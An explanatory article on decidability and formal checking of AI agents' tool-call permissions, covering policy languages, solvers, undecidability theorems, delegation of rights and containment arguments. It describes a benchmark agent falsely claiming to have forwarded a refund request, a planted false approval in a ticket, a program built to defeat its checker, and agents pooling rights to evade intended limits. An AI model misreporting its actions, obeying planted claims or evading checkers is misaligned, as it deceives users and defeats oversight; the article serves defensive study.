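# Decidability and termination in the formal verification of what AI agents may do

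## What does a checker decide about an agent's permitted actions?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model produces a tool call, a structured request such as "refund 40 dollars on order 1182 to this card", and an orchestrating program passes the call to the payment system. A company can check the call before it is passed on. Its engineers can write a permission specification, which states in a formal language which actions the agent may take, on which data and under which conditions. The statements in it are called rules or policies. A checker is a program that checks a proposed call or a plan of many calls against the specification, or checks the text of the specification itself.

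Formal verification uses mathematical proof, mostly by machine, to establish that hardware or software meets a specification. A checker returns a correct verdict every time for some kinds of question, but no program can do this for others, and the checker may run forever or give up. Which kind a company faces depends on how it writes its rules and what it asks about them.

### A refund agent and three tasks

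Take a customer-service agent for an online shop, with three rules:

1. A refund goes only to the payment method that paid for the order.
2. A refund above $200 needs a manager's approval.
3. The agent may refund at most $500 a day in total.

Published test scenarios contain similar rules. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) uses a retail policy that requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. In a support-desk task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), the agent may offer a small goodwill credit, but a larger refund needs approval from Finance.

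A checker can do several different jobs with such rules. The easiest is evaluation, in which it takes one concrete call and returns allow or deny. Suppose the agent proposes a refund of $320 to the card that paid, the day's total stands at $90, and no manager has approved the refund. The checker fills in the values and checks each rule, without any search. The destination matches, and 90 + 320 = 410 is within the daily limit, but 320 exceeds 200 and there is no approval, so the checker returns deny. Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), handles live requests this way. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the engine allows a request if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it, and denies it otherwise. The language has no general loops, and *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) guarantees that this evaluation always terminates.

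*LedgerAgent* (2026) gives an example of the refund rule at this level. A customer returns an order paid for with a gift card and asks for the refund to go to a Mastercard. A gate intercepts the agent's refund call before it runs and checks whether the Mastercard appears in the order's recorded payment history. It does not, so the gate sends the call back for revision. The agent explains the policy, the customer accepts a refund to the gift card, and the resubmitted call goes through.

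A checker's evaluation is reliable only if the facts it uses are correct. In the refund example, the LLM supplies the amount and the destination, but the original payment method, the approval and the day's total have to come from the company's records. In another task in the Era by Eon benchmark, the support ticket contains a planted comment in which the customer claims that a staff member has already agreed to a full refund. A checker that read approvals from ticket text would accept this false claim as an approval, even if it applied the rule correctly.

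Analysis examines the rules themselves across all possible calls. It addresses questions such as "Can any request get an unapproved refund above $200?", which no list of test calls can settle because the list may omit the one bad combination. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes two refund policies: one permits refunds below $100 for gold-tier customers, and the other forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Each looks reasonable alone, but together they block every gold-tier refund because a forbid overrides a permit. AgentCore, the AWS platform, runs the analysis when someone writes or attaches policies, then evaluates each tool call at a gateway while the agent works. According to AWS's *Policy create and update*, the analysis covers a new policy together with all those already in force, but the policy's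 author may choose a mode that skips the analysis and checks only that the policy fits the schema, the declared list of tools and data types.

Neither evaluation nor analysis predicts what the agent will actually do. AWS puts the control outside the model because it considers the LLM non-deterministic and its decisions impossible to predict or guarantee in advance. Oracle, in outlining a similar architecture, says that checking structured actions against formal policies does not prove the model, or the agentic system as a whole, correct. In one wrong reply to the Finance task above, the agent promises the customer the refund, and in another it claims to have passed the request to Finance. Both failures occur in chat text, and the three refund rules apply only if the agent calls the refund tool.

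Some systems shrink the gap by making the agent commit to a plan before it acts. In *Soteria* (2026), the LLM writes a plan, and the Dafny verifier then checks that every tool call meets that tool's precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck halfway, and that every possible execution complies with the policies. This is again analysis, applied to a plan instead of a rule set. It doesn't require predicting which plan the LLM will write, because the check happens after the plan is written and before it runs.

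### Turning a question into a formula

To analyse the refund rules, one writes them as a condition on a call whose details are still open. Let *amount* be a positive whole number of dollars, *dest* the proposed destination, *orig* the original payment method, *approved* a yes-or-no fact, and *spent* the day's total before the call. Then:

```
permitted  =  (dest = orig)
              and (amount ≤ 200 or approved)
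              and (spent + amount ≤ 500)
```

The claim that no large refund is permitted without approval becomes "if *permitted*, then *amount* ≤ 200 or *approved*". It should hold under every interpretation, meaning every choice of values for the five symbols. A formula is valid if it is true under every interpretation and satisfiable if it is true under at least one. Microsoft's *Propositional Logic*, part of the guide to its solver Z3, explains that a formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. If F is true under every interpretation, not-F is true under none, and vice versa.

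Checkers exploit this. Trying all interpretations one by one is hopeless when amounts can be any number, so the checker assumes that a bad call exists and tests whether the assumption can stand. The negated claim is:

```
permitted and amount > 200 and not approved
```

Any call that satisfied the negation would have to satisfy "*amount* ≤ 200 or *approved*", which is part of *permitted*. But the negation also requires *amount* > 200, which rules out the first half, and *not approved*, which rules out the second. The negation is therefore unsatisfiable, so the claim is valid. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver automates such reasoning for formulas over numbers, strings, sets and similar data.

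Now suppose an author splits the rules into two permits, one for refunds up to $200 to the original payment method and one for any refund that a manager has approved. Both keep the daily limit. To check whether a refund can now go to a card that did not pay for the order, the solver receives the combined permits together with *dest* ≠ *orig*. This time it finds values that satisfy them: *approved* is true, *amount* is 300, *spent* is 0, *orig* is card A and *dest* is card B. The second permit allows that call because its author forgot to repeat the rule about the destination. These values are a counterexample, a concrete case in which the claimed property fails. In Cedar's analysis, a counterexample consists of a request and an entity store, which holds the data on users, groups and resources that the policies use.

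In *Understanding Cedar policies*, AWS states the requirement "Refunds are limited to $500 or less" but gives a policy that requires the amount to be less than 500. To decide whether the policy allows every amount that the requirement allows, a checker negates the claim and looks for an amount that satisfies both *amount* ≤ 500 and *amount* ≥ 500. The only solution is exactly 500, which test refunds of $100, $499 and $600 would miss.

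An "unsatisfiable" result can be good or bad, depending on the question being checked. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes an analysis whose formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the policies deny every request, so that result reveals a mistake if the policies were meant to permit something. AWS gives the example of a refund policy that no call can satisfy because it requires the customer's tier to equal both "Gold" and "Platinum", where the policy's writer meant "or".

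A solution can also be correct but not very informative. *MANTRA* (2026) uses Z3 to validate compliance tests for tool-using agents. It starts with the natural query, which combines one set of constraints with the negation of another, but finds this too coarse because the solver could satisfy the negated part in ways that did not isolate the real disagreement.

Validity also depends on how the arithmetic is defined. Lecture slides from the University of Rochester give the example that *x* > *y* implies *x* + 1 > *y* + 1. This holds for the integers but fails for machine integers, where adding 1 to the largest number can wrap around to a negative number. On hardware that wraps, an enormous *amount* could likewise get past the daily limit by making *spent* + *amount* negative, which passes the test "≤ 500". Cedar treats such an overflow as an error instead.

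### Sound, complete, decidable

A checker is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it does not. A program is unsound if it reports that the rules are safe after trying a thousand random refund calls and finding no violation, because an untested call may still break them.

"Complete" has two meanings. In work on provers, it means that a prover finds a proof of every valid formula, given enough time. A very simple prover might treat "*amount* ≤ 200" and "*amount* ≤ 500" as two unrelated yes-or-no statements. It can prove that a permitted refund above $200 has an approval, because that follows from "and", "or" and "not" alone. It can never prove that a refund of at most $200 is also at most $500, however long it runs, because it has no rules about numbers. This prover is sound, because everything it proves is true, but it is incomplete.

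In work on policy analysis, including AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, completeness means that the tool reports a violation only when a real one exists. Suppose we check whether the rules ever permit a single refund above $500. They do not, because the day's total, including that refund, cannot exceed $500. But if the encoding declares *spent* only as an integer, the solver may return *spent* = −100 and *amount* = 600, which add up to 500. This counterexample is a false alarm, because a total of positive refunds is never negative. Adding the constraint *spent* ≥ 0 removes it. Cutler and colleagues describe the same fault in a more realistic setting, where a careless encoding of group membership lets the solver place team A inside team B and team B inside team A.

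The two meanings of completeness concern opposite cases. A complete prover can prove every valid formula, but it may not give an answer on invalid ones. A complete policy analysis reports only real violations. For a policy analysis, soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A tool that reports a violation for every rule set is sound because it misses none, and one that never reports a violation is complete because it raises no false alarms. The two properties are useful together, but even then they don't guarantee that the tool stops.

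A class of questions is decidable if some procedure always stops with a correct yes or no answer to any question in the class. The refund rules need only addition and comparison of whole numbers, equality between payment methods, and yes-or-no facts. Solvers have procedures that decide every formula built from these, at least when it contains no quantifier (an explicit "for every" or "there exists"). These procedures always stop, but they may take longer than anyone will wait.

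A class of questions is semi-decidable if some procedure always stops when the answer is yes but may run forever when the answer is no. Validity in first-order logic, the standard logic with quantifiers, is semi-decidable. A complete prover eventually finds a proof of any valid formula, but it may search forever if the formula is invalid.

### Proof, counterexample or no answer

A check of a claimed property can therefore end in one of three ways. The solver may find the negation unsatisfiable, which proves the claim. It may find the negation satisfiable and return a counterexample, or it may reach neither result. *Z3 API in Python* lists Z3's results for these three cases as unsat, sat and unknown. The Rochester slides describe the third case as "Don't know (or infinite loop)".

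Commercial systems can also fail to reach a verdict. Amazon Bedrock's Automated Reasoning feature tests a model's written answers against a formal policy. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* documents a TOO_COMPLEX result for inputs that the system cannot process within its time limits, such as a long reply with hundreds of interconnected claims about employee benefits. A separate result, NO_TRANSLATIONS, covers text that the system could not turn into logic, so the solver had no formula to work on.

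If a checker gives no answer while an author is analysing rules before deployment, the author loses some time but can simplify a rule and try again. A missing answer is a bigger problem when a tool call is waiting to run. If a customer in a chat is waiting for a refund, for example, the orchestrating program must either release the call without a verdict or hold it back. Holding it indefinitely has the same effect as a denial, except that no rule supports it. The program also cannot tell whether waiting longer will help, because on a semi-decidable question, a prover that has run for ten seconds may be one step from a proof, or there may be no proof to find.

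## Why can a complete prover run forever on an invalid formula?

The three refund rules need no quantifier because they describe a single call. Rules about agents that direct other agents usually need one, as in "every agent may read" or "every agent has a supervisor". First-order logic expresses such rules with predicates, functions and quantifiers. A predicate such as Agent(x) states a property of an object or a relation between several objects. A function such as sub(x) maps one object to another, here an agent x to a sub-agent of x. An interpretation specifies a domain, the collection of objects that "every" and "some" range over, and gives each predicate and function a meaning on that domain. Domains can be any size, including infinite, so a prover cannot establish validity by checking interpretations one by one.

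### Every valid formula has a proof

Provers derive formulas from axioms by fixed rules. In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked whether one particular system of axioms and rules could derive every valid first-order formula. In his 1929 doctoral thesis and a 1930 paper, Kurt Gödel proved that it could, a result known as his completeness theorem.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* (2007) outlines his argument, which shows why some runs never end. Gödel proved that every formula is either satisfiable or refutable, where "refutable" means that its negation has a proof. He expands a rule of the form "for every x there is a y such that some condition holds between them" into a chain, in which the condition must hold between x₀ and x₁, then also between x₁ and x₂, and so on. Any finite part of the chain contains no quantifier, so a program can test it by trying out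 truth values.

Suppose the rule is "every agent is approved and has a sub-agent that is not approved", in a domain that contains only agents. The first link makes x₀ approved and x₁ not approved, but the second link requires x₁ to be approved. Gödel uses this contradiction to prove that the rule is false under every interpretation. Now suppose the rule is only "every agent has a sub-agent". The first n links are then consistent for every n. Gödel showed that the whole rule is satisfiable in such a case, because the finite solutions can be combined into one infinite interpretation. But a program that tests the first link, then the first two, and so on will never finish.

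The completeness theorem means that a program can list the valid formulas. A proof is a finite text, and a program can check whether each line follows from earlier ones. It can therefore generate all texts in order of length, discard those that are not proofs, and print the formulas that the rest prove. Every valid formula eventually appears. If the program searches this way for a proof of an invalid formula, it runs forever because no such proof exists. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), an impossibility proof about gatekeepers for AI agents, explains that denying that a certificate of any kind exists amounts to claiming that every candidate fails, and that this claim need not have a finite certificate of its own.

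Running the prover on the formula and its negation at once would guarantee an answer if one of the two always had a proof, as Alan Turing pointed out in 1936. For most questions about permissions, neither does. If the rules never mention deletion, then "if the rules hold, agent a may delete" is true under some interpretations and false under others, so neither it nor its negation is valid.

A system can still treat the absence of a proof as a "no". *ATA* (2025), an agent system that translates terms and conditions into logic, does this for insurance claims. If the solver finds the rules consistent with "Alice is not covered", the system concludes that she is not covered. The same convention suits permissions, and Cedar, for example, denies requests by default. But the solver must finish, because an unfinished search does not rule out a proof.

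Gödel's better-known incompleteness theorem of 1931 is a separate result. It shows that there is a true statement about the natural numbers that the standard axioms of arithmetic can neither prove nor refute. The completeness theorem guarantees a proof for every formula that is true under every interpretation.

### A program's run as a formula

Gödel's theorem left open whether any method could recognise both valid and invalid formulas. Hilbert and Ackermann had called this question, the *Entscheidungsproblem* (decision problem), the main problem of mathematical logic. Church proved in *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) that no such method exists, and Turing independently reached the same result.

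Both proofs are reductions. A reduction translates each instance of a problem known to be unsolvable into an instance of the new problem, so that a method for solving the new one would also solve the old one. Church started with a system of arithmetic with finitely many extra axioms, whose decision problem he had shown to be unsolvable. He then moved the axioms into the formula, so that a statement Q has a proof in the arithmetic system exactly when "if the axioms, then Q", with the arithmetic symbols replaced by variables, has a proof in pure first-order logic. A method for deciding pure logic would therefore decide the arithmetic system as well. A question about permissions has the same form, "if the rules, then the claim", so a single formula can be as hard to decide as the subject its rules describe.

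Turing's proof is closer to what happens inside a prover. Bezhanishvili and Moss, in *Undecidability of First-Order Logic*, present a variation of it that starts from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. Turing had proved that no program can do this correctly for all programs. His original proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a machine ever prints the digit 0, but uses the same construction.

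The machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a finite table of instructions. The translation needs a few predicates: at step x, square y holds symbol S; at step x, the machine is looking at square y; at step x, the machine is in state q; and step y comes directly after step x. Each instruction becomes a quantified rule, such as "at every step, if the machine is in state 3 and looking at a 1, then at the next step that square holds a blank and the machine is in state 5, one square to the left". The complete formula is:

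```
if    the tape is blank at the first step
      and every step has a next step
      and all the instruction rules hold
then  at some step the machine is in its halting state
```

If the machine halts after 40 steps, the formula has a proof, which derives the situation at step 1 from the starting conditions, the situation at step 2 from that at step 1, and so on up to step 40. Conversely, if the formula is valid, it is true under every interpretation, including the one in which the predicates describe what the machine actually does, so the machine halts. The formula is therefore valid exactly when the machine halts, so a program that decided validity would also decide halting.

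When the machine never halts, the formula is invalid, and a prover that works forward from the premises derives one machine step after another. It is in effect running the machine, so it cannot stop unless it detects that the machine will never halt.

It follows that no program can list the invalid formulas. If one could, a second program could decide whether any formula is valid by generating that list and the list of valid formulas side by side and waiting to see which one the formula appeared on. Restricting the form of formulas does not always make validity decidable. Church added in a footnote that the problem stays unsolvable even for formulas that begin with exactly three "there exists" quantifiers, followed by any number of "for every" quantifiers and then a part without quantifiers.

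### Resolution and the sub-agent rules

Many practical provers use resolution, which derives a contradiction from the negated claim, instead of listing proofs by length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) credits J. A. Robinson's 1965 work with making resolution practical. The prover first rewrites the rules and the negated claim as clauses, which are lists of statements joined by "or", with each variable standing for any object. To express that something exists, the prover introduces a function to name it, so "every agent has a sub-agent" becomes a clause about sub(x).

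Take a specification with three rules. The object a is an agent, every agent x has a sub-agent sub(x) that is also an agent, and every agent may read. We want to know whether it follows that a may delete, so the prover adds the negation of that claim:

```
1.  Agent(a)
2.  not Agent(x)  or  Agent(sub(x))
3.  not Agent(x)  or  MayRead(x)
4.  not MayDelete(a)
```

A resolution step takes two clauses, one containing a statement and the other its negation, and joins what remains of them into a new clause. If the two statements differ, the prover first looks for values of their variables that make them identical, which is called unification. If the claim had been that a may read, clause 4 would be "not MayRead(a)". Resolving it with clause 3, with x set to a, leaves "not Agent(a)". Resolving that with clause 1 leaves the empty clause, which is a contradiction, so two steps are enough to prove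 that the claim follows from the rules.

With deletion, clause 4 cannot be resolved with any other clause, because no clause gives anything the right to delete. Unrestricted resolution still combines the other clauses in every possible way, adds the results and starts another round. Clauses 1 and 2 give Agent(sub(a)). In the next round, Agent(sub(a)) and clause 2 give Agent(sub(sub(a))), and the round after that gives Agent(sub(sub(sub(a)))). Clause 3 adds a right to read for each new sub-agent. Discarding clauses that are special cases of others does not stop this, because Agent(sub(a)) is not a special case of Agent(a). The prover keeps deriving true but useless facts about deeper and deeper sub-agents.

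Resolution is refutation complete, which means that, given enough time, it derives the empty clause from every unsatisfiable set of clauses. For a satisfiable set like this one, the process may never stop, according to Temple University's *3203. Introduction to Artificial Intelligence*. It stops only if it reaches saturation, the point at which no step produces anything new. A saturated set without the empty clause is satisfiable, so the claim is invalid.

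Ordered resolution reaches saturation more often. It ranks statements in advance and resolves a clause only on its highest-ranking statement, which cuts out many steps without losing refutation completeness. If longer statements rank above shorter ones, and MayRead ranks above Agent when the lengths are equal, the highest statement is Agent(sub(x)) in clause 2 and MayRead(x) in clause 3. Clauses 1 and 4 have only one statement each. The only negated statement among the four highest is "not MayDelete(a)", and none of the others matches it. The set is therefore saturated from the start, so the prover stops and reports that the claim does not follow.

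Whether the prover stops depends on the ranking. Suppose every Agent statement ranks above every MayRead statement, however long, and longer statements outrank shorter ones only within the same predicate. This ranking also preserves completeness. But the highest statement in clause 3 is then "not Agent(x)", which resolves with clause 2 to give "not Agent(x) or MayRead(sub(x))". The highest statement in the new clause is again "not Agent(x)", so the next step gives "not Agent(x) or MayRead(sub(sub(x)))", and the prover keeps generating longer clauses forever.

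Another refinement, the set-of-support strategy, requires every step to use the negated claim or something derived from it. On the four clauses it stops at once, because clause 4 can't be resolved with any other clause. If we add a rule that an agent may delete if its sub-agent may, the prover no longer stops, because it derives "not MayDelete(sub(a))" from "not MayDelete(a)", then "not MayDelete(sub(sub(a)))", and so on. Ordered resolution with the ranking by length still stops with this rule, because the highest statement in the new clause is "not MayDelete(sub(x))" and nothing matches it.

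No refinement can stop on every input and remain both sound and refutation complete. Such a refinement would decide first-order validity, which Church and Turing proved impossible. A designer can make the prover always stop by giving up completeness, but then stopping without a contradiction does not show that the formula is invalid.

Refinements are still useful because they shorten searches that succeed. In a small example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, unrestricted resolution takes 21 lines to reach the contradiction and derives one fact six times, while a refinement called linear resolution takes 8 lines.

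Vampire, a prover for first-order logic, uses superposition, a calculus that is related to ordered resolution and has special rules for equality. According to *When Agda met Vampire* (2026), superposition is complete, and Vampire stops only when it can report a theorem or a non-theorem, or when it exceeds a resource limit the user has set.

### Searching for a counterexample at the same time

A prover searches for a proof that a formula is valid. A second program can search for an interpretation that makes the formula false, by trying domains with one object, then two, then three, and so on. Each finite domain allows only finitely many interpretations of the formula's symbols, so the program can test them all.

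This search succeeds immediately for the sub-agent rules. Suppose a is the only object, is its own sub-agent, and is an agent that may read but may not delete. All three rules then hold and the claim fails. There are only 8 interpretations with one object, but there are 512 with two and 41,472 with three, so checking them one by one soon becomes impractical even when a small counterexample exists. An author who objects that no agent is its own sub-agent can add that as a rule, and the search then finds two agents that are each other's sub-agents.

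*Whiel* (2026), a platform for program verification, has Vampire search for a proof and a finite counterexample concurrently, within a shared time limit. If Vampire finds neither, the result is inconclusive.

More time does not always turn an inconclusive result into an answer, because some invalid claims have only infinite counterexamples. Consider rules for delegation:

1. If x may delegate to y, and y may delegate to z, then x may delegate to z.
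2. No agent may delegate to itself.
3. Every agent has some agent to which it may delegate.

Suppose a company with five agents satisfies all three rules. If we start from any agent and move to one of its delegates, then to one of that agent's delegates, and so on, we return to an agent we have already visited after at most five moves. By the first rule, that agent may delegate to itself, which the second rule forbids. The same argument applies to any finite number of agents. With infinitely many agents, all three rules can hold if the agents are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each may delegate to every agent with a higher number.

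These rules do not imply that agent 1 may delete, since in the numbered example nobody needs to have that right. The prover finds no proof because there is none, and unrestricted resolution keeps deriving longer chains of delegates. The search for a finite counterexample tries larger and larger companies, but each breaks one of the rules. Neither search ends, even though a person can describe the counterexample in a sentence.

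A developer could add a third search, this one for infinite interpretations with short descriptions, such as one whose agents are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. It would settle this question and many similar ones. But it could not find a counterexample to every invalid formula, because the three searches together would then decide validity, which no algorithm can do.

Ordinary-looking rules can force an infinite domain. Bezhanishvili and Moss describe an endless line of objects in which the first object follows no other and no two objects have the same successor. We can get the same structure with agents by adding the rules that a is nobody's sub-agent and that no two agents share a sub-agent. Either rule would look sensible in a company's specification, but together with "every agent has a sub-agent", they leave only infinite interpretations.

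### Restricting the question to finite companies

No company has infinitely many agents, so an engineer might ask only whether a formula holds in every finite domain. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that this question is undecidable too, but here the asymmetry between valid and invalid formulas is reversed. A program can list every formula that fails in some finite domain by searching larger and larger domains, but no program can list every formula that holds in all finite domains.

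No prover for claims about finite domains can be complete, whatever axioms one chooses, and the halting problem also explains why. A run that halts leaves a finite record, and a formula can describe a complete record of a machine's run that ends in its halting state. This formula is true in some finite domain exactly when the machine halts, so its negation is true in all finite domains exactly when the machine never halts. If a program could list the formulas that are true in all finite domains, one could run it beside the machine until either the machine halted or the negated formula appeared on the list. That would decide the halting problem, which no program can do.

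*Whiel* has this problem because its questions concern finite domains, while Vampire's proofs cover infinite domains as well. Anything Vampire proves also holds in finite domains, so the verdict "valid" is sound. But some claims hold in every finite domain and fail in an infinite one. An example from the delegation rules is "if rules 1 and 3 hold, some agent may delegate to itself", which is true in every finite company but false for the numbered agents. Vampire cannot prove it and no finite counterexample exists, so both searches would run out of time.

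A fixed maximum number of objects makes the question decidable. If the specification covers at most 50 agents, and every other kind of object has a maximum too, there are only finitely many interpretations. The number may be enormous, but a program can in principle check them all.

### One program for all formulas

The theorems of Church, Turing and Trakhtenbrot show that no single program can answer correctly for every formula in the language they cover. They do not show that any particular formula is unanswerable, and many invalid formulas are easy to refute. For the sub-agent rules, for example, a search of one-object domains finds a counterexample among 8 candidates. The theorems also give no reason to doubt a sound prover's answers, however long a proof takes to find.

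Some smaller languages are still decidable, meaning that a program can answer every question in them. *ATA* notes that satisfiability is undecidable for first-order logic in general, but concludes that the check on its own formulas is decidable and that its prover will always terminate. Whether a particular checker can run forever therefore depends on which formulas it can receive, and the undecidability of the general logic is no evidence that it can.

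In the sub-agent example, the derivation is endless because of the statement that every agent has a sub-agent. Whoever wrote it probably meant the weaker claim that any sub-agent of an agent is also an agent. That claim does not assert that further agents exist, so the prover needs no function sub(x). The only constant in the clauses is then a, and they belong to a decidable fragment of first-order logic.

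## Can anyone decide in advance what an agent will do with its permissions?

Suppose the refund agent writes a script to process a month of returns by calling the refund tool in a loop. Before anyone runs it, the company wants to know whether the script will ever refund a card that wasn't used to pay for the order. This is a question about what the script does, and Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem in 1953 that covers all such questions.

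### Code that an agent writes

Rice's theorem states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Behaviour means what a program outputs or does on each input, not features of its text such as its length. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) includes among its examples whether an agent ever takes an action outside its allowed set.

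For forbidden refunds, a short script is enough to prove it:

```
def script(order):
    other_program()
    refund(order, wrong_card)
```

Let *other_program* be any program that only computes and cannot issue refunds. Suppose a script runs *other_program* and then makes a forbidden refund on its last line. The script makes that refund exactly when *other_program* stops. A checker that could tell, for every script, whether it ever makes a forbidden refund would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

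Melo and colleagues also describe a program that defeats any given checker. The program runs a built-in copy of the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict, so it breaks the rules if the verdict is that it obeys them. An agent that knew the checker's code could write such a program.

A checker can still be sound and always stop if it is allowed to reject some harmless scripts. For example, it could accept a script only if the script never runs generated text as code and sends every refund through a function that looks up the original card itself. This check only reads the script's text, so it always finishes. It rejects any script that contains a direct call to the payment system, even if the call is in a branch that never runs.

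Real computers, however, have finite memory. A program with a million bits of memory has at most 2^1,000,000 states, so a checker could in principle follow it until it stops or repeats a state. Melo and colleagues accept this but point out that the checker would need a much larger computer than the one it checks. They suggest about 2^80 as a tractable limit.

### Rights that agents pass to one another

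The company could stop trying to predict scripts and ask only what its rules allow. Solvers handle that question well for fixed rules like the three on refunds. But an agent platform may let agents create sub-agents and pass rights to them, so the permissions change while the agents work. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that for such systems it can be undecidable whether a right will ever reach a new holder.

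Their model records permissions in an access matrix. Each row belongs to a subject, something that can act, such as a process or an agent. Each column belongs to an object, such as a file, and subjects count as objects too. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. The matrix changes only through commands, which may test whether certain rights are present and then carry out a fixed list of operations. The six possible operations are entering or deleting a right, creating or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object. Commands contain no loops and cannot call one another.

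Two commands in this style describe a simple platform for agents:

```
command SPAWN(parent, child)
    create subject child
    enter own into (parent, child)

command DELEGATE_READ(giver, receiver, file)
    if own in (giver, receiver) and read in (giver, file)
    then enter read into (receiver, file)
```

Suppose a company allows its planning agent to read the customer file. The agent spawns a worker and delegates the right to read to it. The worker can now spawn its own helper and delegate the right again, although the company may have meant the delegation to stop with the worker.

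Harrison and colleagues say that a command leaks a right if it enters the right into a matrix cell that did not contain it. They add that leaks are not necessarily bad, because any useful system passes rights on. So before asking whether a right can leak, one removes from the matrix the subjects trusted not to pass it on, which makes the answer informative. An initial matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands by the remaining subjects can leak that right.

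To prove that safety is undecidable, Harrison and colleagues built a Turing machine out of commands. A chain of subjects represents the tape, with each subject owning the next, much as a planner owns a worker that owns a helper. Each subject stands for one square, and the symbol on that square is a right the subject has over itself. The subject at the machine's current square also has a right over itself named after the machine's state.

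Each instruction of the machine becomes a command. For the instruction "in state 3, reading a 1, write a blank, move one square to the left and go to state 5", the command takes two subjects and tests that the first owns the second and that the second has the rights "3" and "1" over itself. It then deletes those two rights, gives the second subject the right "blank" over itself, and gives the first the right "5" over itself. If the machine moves beyond the last square used so far, the command creates a new subject. At most one command applies at any moment, so the matrix follows the machine exactly, and the right named after the halting state appears only if the machine halts. A procedure that decided whether this right can leak would therefore decide the halting problem.

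Safety can remain undecidable even if the company fixes its commands. Harrison and colleagues note that a fixed set of commands can simulate a universal machine, which runs any program written on its tape, so no procedure decides safety for that set and every initial matrix. As with first-order validity, a search is sure to end for only one of the two answers. A program that tries longer and longer sequences of commands will find a leak if there is one, but it may search forever if there is none.

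Some restrictions make the question decidable. If no command creates anything, the matrix has a fixed size and only finitely many states, so a program can explore them all. This can still take very long. Harrison and colleagues proved that the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. They point out that capping the number of objects, as every real system does, makes safety decidable but not easy to decide.

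Another decidable case allows creation but limits each command to one operation. Commands can test only whether a right is present, not whether it is absent, so deletion never helps to cause a leak. A command that creates a subject cannot also give anyone a right over it, so new subjects start out indistinguishable and one can replace all the others. The shortest leak therefore needs at most one creation, followed by commands that each add a missing right. With *g* kinds of right, |S| initial subjects and |O| initial objects, at most *g*(|S| + 1)(|O| + 1) + 1 commands come before the one that causes the leak. For 3 rights, 4 subjects and 10 objects, this is 166. A program can try all sequences up to that length, and Harrison and colleagues mention a faster method. But they call such systems "not terribly realistic", and the result does not cover SPAWN, which performs two operations.

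Also in 1976, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in which a program can decide safety in time proportional to the system's size, according to *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* of a textbook on computer security. In these take-grant systems, an agent with the "take" right over another can acquire any right the other holds, and an agent with the "grant" right over another can give it any right the first agent holds. Agents can create any number of new agents.

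Consider a manager that may take rights from a worker but may not grant it any. The manager may delete order records and the worker may not. It looks as if rights can flow only from worker to manager, but the two can reverse the flow:

1. The worker creates a new agent and keeps the take and grant rights over it.
2. The manager takes from the worker the right to grant to the new agent.
3. The manager grants the new agent the right to delete.
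4. The worker takes that right from the new agent.

The direction of a take or grant right therefore does not matter if the agents cooperate. When these rights run only between agents, an agent can obtain a given right exactly when a chain of take and grant rights, pointing either way, links it to an agent that already has that right. A program can test this by following each link once. But the rules are crude, because an agent that can grant rights to another can pass on every right it holds. A company cannot, for example, let a manager share the right to read but not the right to delete.

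### The argument that containment is impossible

Computability theory also underlies a broader claim, that nobody can reliably contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) defines a function Harm(R, D) that would report whether a program R with input D will harm humans. A control program would then run R if and only if Harm returned "false". The paper uses the same trick as in the refund script to prove that no such function exists. Its program runs an arbitrary Turing machine and then harms humans, so it does harm if and only if the machine halts.

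This proof covers all programs, but a company or laboratory wants to know about the one it has built. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, makes this objection and notes that engineers routinely establish what particular programs will do.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the objection by assuming that a superintelligence can simulate any Turing machine, with inputs as complex as the state of the world. Fixing the program is then not enough, for the same reason that fixing the commands isn't in the access matrix. If R runs whatever program it finds in its input and then does harm, no procedure decides Harm(R, D) for every D. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, and that an AI doesn't need to execute them to solve real problems.

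CSER's reply concedes more than it needs to. An agent that can run any Python script can simulate any Turing machine, up to its memory limit, and many companies want agents that write and run scripts. But an agent that can run any computation cannot necessarily take any action. If the scripts can reach the payment system only through a gate that blocks refunds to the wrong card, no script can make such a refund, and nobody has to predict what the scripts compute. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on the same distinction in their proof, where they assume that the simulated machine cannot hurt anyone because it is isolated from the outside world.

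Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment strictly. The control must stop R when it would do harm and allow it otherwise, so a control that blocks every doubtful action fails the definition even though it lets no harm through. They conclude that in practice one must accept a small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. Their proof does not rule out a control whose only errors are refusals of harmless actions.

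Their argument is more persuasive about what the gate should check. Nobody knows how to write "harms humans" as a condition on a tool call. They also cite experiments in which a person playing a confined AI tried to talk its guard into letting it out, and note that complete isolation would forfeit the AI's benefits. These obstacles are serious, but they concern how to specify harm and close every channel, and they would remain even if the halting problem were solvable. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* returns to the mathematical argument, using the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable ways.

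### Systems that always halt

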